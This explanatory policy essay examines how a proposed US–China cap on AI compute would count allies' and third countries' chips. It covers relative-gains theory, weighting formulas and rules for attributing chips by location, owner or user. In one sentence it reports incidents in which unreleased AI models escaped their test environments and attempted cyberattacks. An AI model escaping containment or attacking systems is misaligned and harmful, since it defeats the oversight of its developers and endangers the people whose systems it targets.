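# Counting Allies and Third States in a US–China Limit on AI Compute

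## What a US–China compute cap would limit, and why other countries matter to it

A US–China compute cap is a proposed arms control agreement under which the United States and China would limit the processing power they put into artificial intelligence. The two governments have no such agreement and are not negotiating one. The idea attracts interest because training and running the strongest AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can find and count chips but not algorithms.

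Most AI chips are in the US and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Roughly 18% went to other countries.

Other countries' 18% share of AI compute is too large for negotiators to ignore, since it is nearly twice China's share. Counting all of it as American would raise the US lead over China from about 7:1 to 9:1, while counting all of it as Chinese would cut the lead to 2.6:1. Neither extreme is realistic, but negotiators have to decide how to count the 18% before they can know what balance they are agreeing to.

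### The basic terms

*Compute* here means the processing power of specialised AI chips, such as the Nvidia processors in a data centre. The term does not cover the power station that supplies the data centre, even if the chips cannot run without it.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. They divide a chip's peak operations per second (at 8-bit precision, a common format for AI work) by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Ten thousand chips that are half as fast as an H100 therefore count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same figure may not be equally useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents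 for January 2026.

A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on the compute a party may hold or use. For example, the cap might be 10 million H100-equivalents for the US and 5 million for China. The *compute ratio* is one side's counted compute divided by the other's, which is 2 in this example.

*Relative gains* are what a state gains compared with what others gain. If the US has 72 units of compute and China has 10, a deal that lets each add 10 more gives them equal absolute gains. But it doubles China's stock while adding about a seventh to the US stock, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute falls from 7.2 to 4.1. An American official who cares about relative gains could call that a loss. A Chinese official could reply that the gap is still 62 units.

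Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the US and China froze their stocks and everyone else's grew at that rate, the outsiders' 18 units would become 45 after one year and about 112 after two, more than the 82 that the two powers hold together. The outsiders' stocks might well grow more slowly, since American buyers account for most of the current demand, but a cap would leave chipmakers looking for new customers.

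### Limiting the stock or limiting the training run

A cap on total compute limits all the compute a country can use, whether to train new models or to run copies of finished ones. Each side is trading away part of its stock, so a million chips in an allied country matter in much the same way as a million at home, provided the ally would share them. The bargain therefore depends directly on the total compute in each bloc.

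A *training threshold* limits the computation used to train any single model. A country could own ten times as many chips as its rival and still comply, so a negotiator learns little from adding up allies' chips. Other countries matter mainly as places where somebody could carry out a training run above the threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) already contains a full draft of a threshold treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental work, could wipe out humanity. The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one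 followed by 24 zeros), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public in 2025, took about four times as much compute as this strict ban would permit.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. If it achieves half of that in practice, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, one chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a billion chip-seconds. A thousand H100s would finish it in under twelve days. Sixteen would need about two years, which may be part of why the draft allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities.

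The chips outside the two powers, 18 percent of 15 million, come to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A small third state with a thousand chips would have less than 0.05 percent of those, too few to matter under a total cap, but under a training threshold it could break the whole arrangement. A threshold therefore spares negotiators the argument over whose chips belong to which bloc, but it requires inspectors almost everywhere.

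Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A US–China deal without worldwide enforcement would last longer, but they expect the next closest actor to catch up too, probably within a couple of years. Under their proposed agreement, the US and China would be the first members of a governing Executive Council, which other states with real power over AI development could join. The coalition would recruit other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use sanctions where those offers failed. Scher and colleagues believe that if both governments are worried enough, the two can bring in the other potential developers or suppress AI development elsewhere to the point where it poses no threat.

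The agreement depends heavily on that belief, which has little support beyond the general influence of the two countries. It assumes that Washington and Beijing would use that influence jointly, including against their own friends. The Council's design also gives other states a reason to hesitate. Scher and colleagues keep its membership small so that the rules can change quickly, which means most states that joined would have no vote on the rules they had to follow. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

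### Where the talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about amounts of compute. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit in September 2026, while Donald Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After the visit, the Chinese side announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

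The White House announced the same two items but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". The Associated Press reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

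In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

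As of early December 2026, there is an incident channel, a plan to swap testing methods and a pledge about military decisions. These measures concern how people build and use AI systems, and don't limit how many chips anyone may own.

A cap would also face a stated American objection. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. A limit that binds only the two countries could perhaps overcome this objection, but each added rule about what other countries may build would make that harder.

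US chip policy already extends to third states. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, and according to AsiaOne the new steps cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. American officials thus treat a chip in another country as a Chinese gain if a Chinese company is using it, and they would very likely do the same in a treaty negotiation.

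### Second place, but measured against whom?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China would not want a cap that fixes it permanently in second place. They propose a "pacing" deal, in which both countries slow down together. To get one, they say, the US must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI development. They were writing after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development, following incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

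The threat is meant to make refusal worse for China, and the hardware figures suggest that it could. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. On those numbers, China would trail the US with or without a deal, and by more without one. But the problem Goldstein and Salib raise remains, because a government can tolerate being behind in a race it still hopes to win and yet refuse to sign a document that says it will stay behind.

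The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, starts from the same fact but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that China strongly favours arms control for AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The first reason is easier to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib than it seems, because "compute cap" could describe two different limits. A country that is behind has good reason to like a limit that holds the leader still while it catches up, and to dislike one that freezes the existing ratio.

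The charge that China would cheat is harder to assess. Chip smuggling is weak evidence for it, because the shipments evaded American export rules, which China never agreed to. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, and its trade data fit a pattern of more than $3 billion in chips passing through Malaysia. This is somewhat better evidence that a third country makes a convenient route around a limit.

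Goldstein and Salib's claim leaves open which countries to count when deciding who is in second place, and any drafter would have to settle that first. Suppose a treaty caps the US and China at 40 units of compute each, while America's allies hold another 10 that no limit covers. China has then drawn level with the US alone but trails the US and its allies together by 50 to 40, and the allies can keep building.

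Some Americans already count the US and its allies together. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, argues that "the US and its allies" must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. If one side describes its lead this way, Chinese negotiators have good reason to describe their deficit the same way. American negotiators could answer that the US does not control its allies' chips, and that France or Japan may decline to lend theirs in a crisis. Both positions are reasonable, but they would lead to different treaties.

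A drafter would have to settle roughly the following, in this order:

1. How much do outsiders really change each rival's fear of losing ground? An ally's chips might matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how likely the ally is to share them and on how many other countries are in the race.
2. Which country does a given chip belong to? A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents has three plausible answers. The treaty needs an *attribution rule* that picks one.
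3. Which allies count toward a power's total, and do they count in full? Adding them in is *bloc accounting*. Negotiators of earlier arms treaties faced the same problem with allied missiles and warships, and their solutions are the obvious place to look for models.
4. What happens when a country outside the treaty keeps building? Some of that growth would be *leakage*, which the cap itself causes as chips, money and customers move abroad. A *non-circumvention clause* would forbid the two powers to evade their limits through other states. An *escalator clause* would let them exceed those limits if an outsider built past a stated level.
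5. Do the general rules survive the awkward cases? The Gulf states host large sites with foreign owners. The European Union is an ally that wants more independence, and Russia has nuclear weapons but little compute. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that everyone else would be counting.

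## Estimating how outsiders change each rival's fear of losing ground

A government that cares about relative gains may turn down a treaty that would leave it better off, because the other side would gain more. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens. Realists think it happens often, because no world government protects states from one another and each has to consider whether today's partner will be a stronger enemy tomorrow. Liberal institutionalists think states care mostly about their own gains. One question in this debate, whether the presence of other states makes it easier or harder for two rivals to strike a deal, bears directly on a compute cap.

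### Why more states might mean less fear

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted the realist premise that states care about relative gains but rejected most of what realists concluded from it. Snidal found that this concern does obstruct cooperation when only two states compete, but matters much less when there are more. Suppose two states in a region of many sign a trade deal and one gains more. The one that gains less has lost ground to its partner, but it has gained ground on every neighbour that got nothing.

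According to a project summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Snidal used a model that the realist Joseph Grieco had adapted in 1988 for states that care about relative gains. He considered two states that cooperate while one or more others stay outside.

A simplified formula, which is not in Snidal's own notation, is enough to check the reasoning. A state values a deal at

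a − r·Σ(w·g)

Here *a* is the state's own gain and *g* is the gain of each other state. The weight *w* measures how much the state minds that country's gains, and the weights sum to 1. The symbol Σ adds up the products w·g over all the other states. The factor *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the state cares about relative gains overall.

The formula combines two motives. A state with r = 0 cares only about its own gain, a, while a state with r = 1 cares only about its average lead over the others, a − Σ(w·g). Weighting these motives by 1 − r and r gives (1 − r)·a + r·(a − Σ(w·g)), which simplifies to a − r·Σ(w·g).

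Suppose a state with r = 1 would gain 2 from a deal and its rival would gain 3. If there are no other states, the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the state, which rejects it. If there are also three outsiders that gain nothing, and the state weights the four others equally, at 0.25 each, the deal is worth 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.25 and the state accepts. One outsider would be enough, since the rival's weight would then be 0.5 and the deal would be worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

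The deal and the rival are unchanged in this example, but the state accepts because it gives a quarter of its attention to the rival and the rest to countries it has just overtaken.

### Signing a deal and keeping it

After agreeing to stop building chips, each state must still decide whether to actually stop. Snidal's paper models this kind of decision as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Realists often use this game to represent world politics, and Snidal found that concern with relative gains gives them good reason to when there are only two players.

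Suppose, for example, that two powers can each stop building or carry on. If both stop, each gains 4, and if both carry on, each gains 2. If only one stops, it gains 1 and the other gains 3. A state that cares only about its own gains has no reason to cheat if its rival stops, because it gains 4 by stopping too and only 3 by carrying on.

With r = 0.5, stopping together is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 to each, while carrying on alone is worth 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Carrying on is also the better reply to a rival that carries on (1 against −0.5). A moderate concern with relative gains therefore turns a fairly easy problem into a prisoner's dilemma. This happens only when r is above one third, which fits another of Snidal's findings, that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

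With three outsiders that gain nothing, stopping together is again better than cheating alone. With equal weights, stopping together is worth 3.5 and cheating alone about 2.9. In this example, cheating would not be the better choice at any value of r up to 1.

Outsiders, however, do little to reassure officials who believe a rival could gain a decisive lead in AI. Much of the case for expecting cooperation to last is that a government can usually respond to cheating later. But *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's note for students, points out that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other, and there is then no later round in which to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a two-country pause in AI development, treats a decisive lead as the goal a secret programme would have to reach when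 the two countries are equals.

### What if only one rival matters?

Equal weights describe Washington poorly in 2026, because few American officials worry about Canadian data centres. If the United States puts a weight of 0.9 on China and splits the other 0.1 among three outsiders that gain nothing, the deal is worth 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7. A state with r = 1 rejects this deal whenever its weight on the rival exceeds two thirds, however many outsiders there are.

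Grieco made a broader complaint in a published exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Unequal weights are one way to quantify that complaint. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof intended to show that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

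Who won that debate matters less here than one might expect. Snidal had already allowed in 1991 that relative gains may shape the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most central, and a compute cap between the US and China looks much like that case. A proof about the number of states also can't establish how much weight Washington gives to China. If that weight stays at 0.9, the hundredth outsider will help no more than the third did.

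### Percentages, and states that split

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the result on different grounds, disputing two assumptions he thought were hidden in the existing analysis. The first is that states compare absolute amounts, when in his view they compare percentages. The second is that additional states appear from nowhere. Mosher argued that at present the number of states rises because an existing state breaks up. After replacing both assumptions, he found that relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises.

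A short calculation illustrates how the two changes work together. Let two states hold 10 units each, and let a deal add 2 units to the first (20%) and 3 to its rival (30%). With r = 1, the deal is worth −1 unit, or −10 percentage points, to the first state. Now suppose the rival splits into halves that hold 5 units and gain 1.5 each. The average gain of the others falls from 3 units to 1.5, so the deal becomes worth 0.5 units to the first state. But each half still gains 30%, so the deal is still worth −10 points in percentage terms. If only one half took part and the other gained nothing, the average would drop to 15% and the deal would be worth 5 points, so a breakup can still sometimes make a deal acceptable.

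The point about percentages mostly carries over to compute. American officials would surely notice a deal that doubled China's stock and added only a seventh to their own. But percentages also make very small states look alarming. A country that goes from 2 units to 4 has also doubled its stock, but it still has less than 6% of what the US has.

Weighting each country by its share of compute corrects for this. The weighted average of the countries' percentage gains then equals the percentage growth in the rest of the world's total compute. This is a sensible default, at least for a first estimate.

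The point about breakups applies less well to compute, because a new compute power arises when a country buys chips. But Mosher's results also predict what happens when states merge, with the European Union as the example, and this is highly relevant because counting a bloc as one power merges its states on paper. If an American negotiator counts France and Japan separately and a Chinese negotiator counts them as part of one American bloc, they will get different answers from the same chips.

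### Under a cap, the outsiders gain too

So far we have assumed that outsiders gain nothing. That assumption fits a trade deal, where a country that doesn't sign misses the benefits, but not a compute cap, where the two parties stop building and everyone else may continue.

The calculation that follows extends the simplified formula to this case, and Snidal is not responsible for it. Keep the same two rivals, with gains of 2 and 3, but let each of the three outsiders gain 4. With equal weights and r = 1 the deal is worth

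2 − 0.25 × (3 + 4 + 4 + 4) = −1.75

The same outsiders that turned a rejection into an acceptance now make the deal worse than it would be without them. This happens because shifting weight from the rival to the outsiders makes a deal more attractive if the outsiders gain less than the rival does, and less attractive if they gain more.

| Who is being compared | Weight on rival | Each outsider's gain | Value at r = 1 | Value at r = 0.5 |
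|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two rivals alone | 1 | none present | −1 | 0.5 |
| Five states, equal weights | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.625 |
| Five states, rival dominates | 0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.65 |
| Five states, equal weights | 0.25 | 4 | −1.75 | 0.125 |
| Five states, rival dominates | 0.9 | 4 | −1.1 | 0.45 |

In a trade deal, concentrating on the rival therefore removes the reassurance that bystanders would have given, but under a cap it protects the deal from their growth. With a weight of 0.9 on the rival, growing outsiders lower the value at r = 1 from −0.7 to −1.1, much less than the drop from 1.25 to −1.75. So if the United States were preoccupied with China, it might sign a cap that it would refuse if it were worried about every country.

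The outsiders' gain of 4 comes from the safety that the cap provides, which they get without giving anything up. An outsider that would have built the same chips anyway gets no extra chips from the treaty unless some leak to it, and any gain from leakage would be on top of the 4.

That safety is a *public good*, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. If a cap prevents a catastrophe that would have killed people everywhere, Brazil is safer too, whether or not it signed. Suppose the extra safety is worth 4 to every country. The US gives up growth worth 2, China gives up growth worth 1 because it was building more slowly, and the outsiders give up nothing. The net gains are then 2 for the US, 3 for China and 4 for each outsider, as in the example.

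In the CORDIS summary, an unnamed researcher says that Snidal modelled only two cooperating states but made very general claims, and that his conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states that care about both relative and absolute gains. The evidence is the researcher's own MA dissertation, and the summary gives no proof, so the criticism deserves little weight. Still, the formula supports it here. With r = 1, the value of shared safety cancels out completely, leaving only the growth each state gave up compared with what the others gave up. If shared safety were worth 40 instead of 4, the net gains would be 38, 39 and 40, but the equally weighted deal would still be worth −1.75.

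Taken literally, r = 1 means that a state would not care if everyone died together. No government is like that, so r = 1 is best read as a worst case.

With equal weights, the deal breaks even at r = 0.53 if safety is worth 4 and at about r = 0.96 if safety is worth 40. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore mind other countries' gains very much and still sign.

Whether governments do take it seriously is uncertain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines when states should be able to leave or relax such agreements, notes that signatories may hold stronger or weaker beliefs about the risks. It argues that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably both believe the danger is grave, citing a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading figures from both countries. Scientists and company heads do not speak for their governments, however,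 and a state might instead negotiate to slow its rival.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce treaty rules themselves, reaches a similar view of safety. It models a race mainly between two states or blocs to find the type of agreement under which defecting first would least improve a party's chance of winning. An agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a defector then loses more by leaving. A third builder complicates this, because a party that keeps the agreement then loses ground to two competitors, one of which never agreed to any limits.

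The obvious remedy is to bring the outsiders into the treaty, but a larger treaty can be harder to maintain. *A Theory of International Co-operation* finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer, though that number may be fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

### How many compute powers are there?

History offers some support for Snidal's optimism if the world is multipolar, meaning it has several great powers. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) looked at Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains are not very important in a multipolar world. This is partly because alliances shift, so a state that cuts off a partner for gaining too much can't be confident that this makes it any safer.

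Both pairs of countries ended up at war, so the cases offer less reassurance. They suggest that governments did not worry much about relative gains, but not that the governments were right. Liberman also expected that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, and US export controls have proved that wrong for AI chips. This may be because there are no longer several great powers.

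One can estimate the number of compute powers by squaring each country's share of world compute, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten equal countries give an answer of 10, and a single country that owns everything gives 1. Take Epoch AI's estimates of 72% for the US and 10% for China, and assume for simplicity that nine other states hold 2% each:

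1 ÷ (0.72² + 0.10² + 9 × 0.02²) = 1 ÷ 0.532 ≈ 1.9

By this measure there are about two compute powers, even though the calculation includes eleven countries. The nine small states barely affect the result, which would fall only to 1.8 if they were combined into one country with an 18% share. Snidal's reassurance depends on having a good number of competitors, so it is very weak here.

The answer depends heavily on whose data is used. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the Chinese and American economies, cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute. The white paper puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39% and the US share at 31%. If nine states divide the remaining 30% equally, the number of compute powers rises to 3.9. The deal is worth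 −1 to two lone rivals, who would reject it, but it is worth 1 when there are four equal powers and the outsiders are idle.

These figures are second-hand and very hard to reconcile with estimates of where AI chips have gone, so 1.9 is a much better guess. But a Chinese delegation could bring these figures to the talks, and the two sides might then disagree about where the world's AI chips are before discussing any limits.

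Even with good data, the index is crude. Two countries with 63% and 37% would also score about 1.9, though their rivalry would be very different from one between 72% and 10%. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests why the difference matters. In its main case, the follower has less compute and is six months behind in capability. After two years of a pause, the leader has 5.74 months to answer a secret advance. Between equals, the time is only 3.86 months, because a secret programme then runs only on its own research. Agreements between near equals therefore need more monitoring and end sooner, so a ratio that feels fairer to the side that is behind may be harder to police.

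Another weakness is that the index measures compute at a single point in time, while a cap would change how compute is distributed. If the two powers froze their compute and the outsiders' compute grew at the recent pace of chip sales, the number of compute powers would rise from 1.9 to more than 5 in two years. A cap would create the multipolar world that is supposed to make deals easier, but it would do so by letting the outsiders gain ground on both powers, which is the case in which outsiders make deals harder.

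A country's share of installed chips also doesn't measure its power over everyone else's supply. Taiwan could own almost no AI chips and still be able to stop most of the world from getting new ones. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for this, since "specific leverage" over AI development could earn a state a seat on the governing council. Chip share can also be a poor measure of capability. A third country with modest compute and excellent researchers might be closer behind the leader than its share of chips implies. This matters because *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that what states want from an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next closest state, and it puts the US about seven months ahead of China.

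### Choosing the weights

No formula can supply the weights, but a negotiator can at least choose them openly. The steps below use the running example from Washington's side.

1. Estimate what each country would build with the cap and without it. The difference, together with its share of the added safety, is its gain. In the example this is 2 for the US, 3 for China and 4 for each outsider.
2. Start with shares of compute. China has 10 of the 28 units outside the US, so its starting weight in Washington is 0.36. Seen from Beijing, the US has 72 of the 90 units outside China, a weight of 0.80. Before politics comes in at all, Beijing has far more reason to fix its eyes on one rival.
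3. Adjust for intentions. Ask how likely each country is to use its chips against the state doing the estimate, or to lend them to the rival. Washington might count China's compute in full, that of seven friendly states at a tenth and that of two unaligned states at a half. That leaves 10 units for China, 1.4 for the friends and 2 for the unaligned. Dividing by the total of 13.4 gives weights of about 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15.
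4. Set r separately, from the security situation. Robert Powell, Grieco's other opponent in 1993, argued a year later that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how threatened it is, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence. So r should rise if officials think a lead in AI could disarm them, and fall if they think their nuclear deterrent would survive it.
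5. Look for the break-even point. With the weights from step 3, the others' average gain is about 3.25, and Washington would accept the deal if its r were below 2 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.61. It is easier to argue about whether American concern is above or below 0.61 than to name its exact value.

The same calculation is then needed for Beijing. Using Beijing's unadjusted weights, the others gain 2.4 on average and China gains 3, so China would accept at any r. This result is suspect, given Goldstein and Salib's argument that China would resist a treaty that fixed it in second place. The formula counts changes but ignores rank, and a country can gain on the leader and still hate the rank that the treaty gives it.

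Other signs that the weights are wrong are easier to miss. One is that the answer depends on how many countries are listed. In the equally weighted example, adding ten tiny countries that gain nothing raises the deal's value from 1.25 to 1.79, even though listing them would not make Washington fear China any less. Another is that the answer flips when two close allies are entered as one.

Official behaviour is also a good check. An estimate that puts almost no weight on countries where Chinese companies rent computing power conflicts with the latest US chip rules, which probably reflect what the officials who wrote them fear. Those officials may not all have the same fears, however. Milner, in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review of books by Grieco and another scholar, observed that recent work on cooperation tended to focus on the international system as a whole.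 That focus is little help to a negotiator whose commerce and defence departments would assign different weights to the same countries.

The hardest fault to spot comes from making the weights sum to 1. If Russia acquired 20 units of compute next year, the US weight on Russia would rise and its weight on China would have to fall, as if a new enemy made the old one less dangerous. Real fears can add up, so when a new threat appears, an analyst should raise r along with the newcomer's weight. The analyst should also be wary of any estimate in which the US fears China less because it has started to fear another country.

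## Deciding which country a chip belongs to

Any estimate of who would gain from a cap starts with how much compute each country has, and analysts can disagree about that even when they are looking at the same chips. Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of them to a Chinese AI firm. The chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. If the company holds them through a Malaysian subsidiary, their direct owner is also Malaysian, and only the subsidiary's parent is American.

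Each answer describes a real kind of control. Malaysia's government could seize the building or cut off its electricity. The American company could end the contract, and Washington could order it to. The Chinese firm gets the benefit of the computing, including any model it trains.

### Location

A location rule assigns each chip to the country where it is located. It measures what a government could inspect or seize, and inspectors can apply it fairly simply, by going to a building and counting. Under this rule, the 10,000 chips in the example are Malaysian, so they don't count toward the US or Chinese limit.

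The rule needs customs records, a register of data centres and repeat visits, because a customs record shows that a chip entered a country but not that it stayed. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI is uncertain whether the other 50,000 went to China.

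Software might help determine where a chip is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that chip designers add a feature that would let a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). This would be enough for an export control that forbids one destination, but a treaty would have to establish where the chip is.

The easiest way to get around a location rule is to build data centres abroad and use the chips over the internet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset notes that the largest US cloud firms already build in other countries fairly often, so American companies would hardly have to change what they do. Chinese firms could rent chips abroad. A location rule used alone would limit the number of chips inside the US and China but leave both with nearly unlimited access to compute elsewhere.

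### Direct owner

A rule based on direct ownership assigns a chip to the country of whoever has the legal right to use it, rent it out or sell it. If the American cloud company holds the 10,000 chips itself, they count as American even if it moves them to Thailand, so building abroad no longer helps the United States stay under its limit.

Inspectors would need sales records and notice of every resale. The US government does not get all of this even for the chips it controls, so CNAS proposed that companies notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

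Even with complete paperwork, a chip might not have a single clear owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, notes in its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, secure its software and use its computing power. Outside investors or a property developer may also own part of the chips. Epoch AI informally credits such chips to the technology company that appears to control them. A treaty would need a firmer rule, such as dividing the chips of a 60–40 joint venture in that proportion.

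A company can get around this rule by registering a subsidiary abroad. If a Chinese firm buys chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, they count toward Malaysia's total. Some Chinese AI firms have bought chips this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. One unnamed source told the newspaper that the number of chips was probably in the hundreds of thousands. That is thin evidence, but even the low end of that range would matter, since China had only about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

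### Ultimate parent

A parent rule assigns a chip to the country of the company at the top of the corporate group. This identifies which government can give orders to the people who decide what happens to the chips. Under this rule, the 10,000 chips in the example are American even if a Malaysian subsidiary holds them, and chips held by a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary are Chinese.

Ownership records are company registers, shareholder lists and sometimes private agreements about who controls a firm, and they can be very hard to get. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The press has described the company as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of purchases from 2022 to 2025. If inspectors could not determine who owned Megaspeed, they would not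 know which country's total should include well over 100,000 chips.

Owners could also hide their stakes by using nominees or move a headquarters to a neutral country. Some companies have no parent. If a Chinese and an Emirati investor each hold half of a cloud firm, the drafters must either split its chips between the two countries or set a percentage at which a shareholder counts as the parent. Investors can then avoid counting as the parent by buying just under that percentage.

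### User

A user rule measures who benefits from the computing. The 10,000 chips count as Chinese because a Chinese firm is running its software on them. This rule comes closest to what American officials worry about, judging by their latest export controls.

This rule also needs the most records, because a building's customers can change within an hour, while its chips change over months. Inspectors would need rental contracts, customers' identities and usage logs, all of which cloud companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. They would also have to count how long the chips were rented. If the Chinese firm rents the 10,000 chips for three months, a fair annual figure is 2,500.

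"Using" a chip is somewhat hard to define. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, but the chips still count as American when the cloud companies they rent from are American too. But suppose a Chinese business sends questions to an American company's model running on chips in Malaysia. Both companies are using the chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* restricted renting raw computing power to train the most advanced models, but added no restrictions on access to finished models through apps and programming interfaces. This distinction would suit a training threshold better than a cap on total compute, which also covers running models.

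A renter could get around the rule by using front companies or resellers, or by splitting its work among many providers so that no single contract looks large.

### Why one dataset gives 7:1 and another 14:1

Epoch AI publishes estimates by location and by owner, and they give very different pictures of the American lead.

The 72% and 10% shares, and therefore the 7:1 ratio, come from Epoch AI's location estimate, which is based on customs records and domestic chip production figures.

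To estimate ownership, Epoch AI started with how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold. It then divided these among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Where the evidence was uncertain, it ran many simulations with different plausible values and reported the middle result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone held about 25%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

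Dividing 71 by 5 gives a ratio of about 14:1. This counts only the five giants among American owners, so the full American share would be higher.

The ownership and location figures are not comparable enough to show that switching from location to ownership doubles the American lead. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, while the location figure, published in October 2026, covers shipments from 2022 onwards. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, roughly half of all the compute delivered by September 2026 would have arrived after the ownership data ended. The two figures also count individual chips at different times. A chip enters the ownership data when its maker records the sale, but the first buyer may be a server assembler who takes weeks or months to pass it on.

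The Chinese shares give even more reason for caution. If the choice of rule explained the whole drop from 10% to 5%, foreigners would have to own about half of the chips in China, which is hard to believe. Smuggling is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips, but customs data may include some, because Chinese officials seem to have recorded servers arriving from Malaysia that Malaysia never recorded as leaving.

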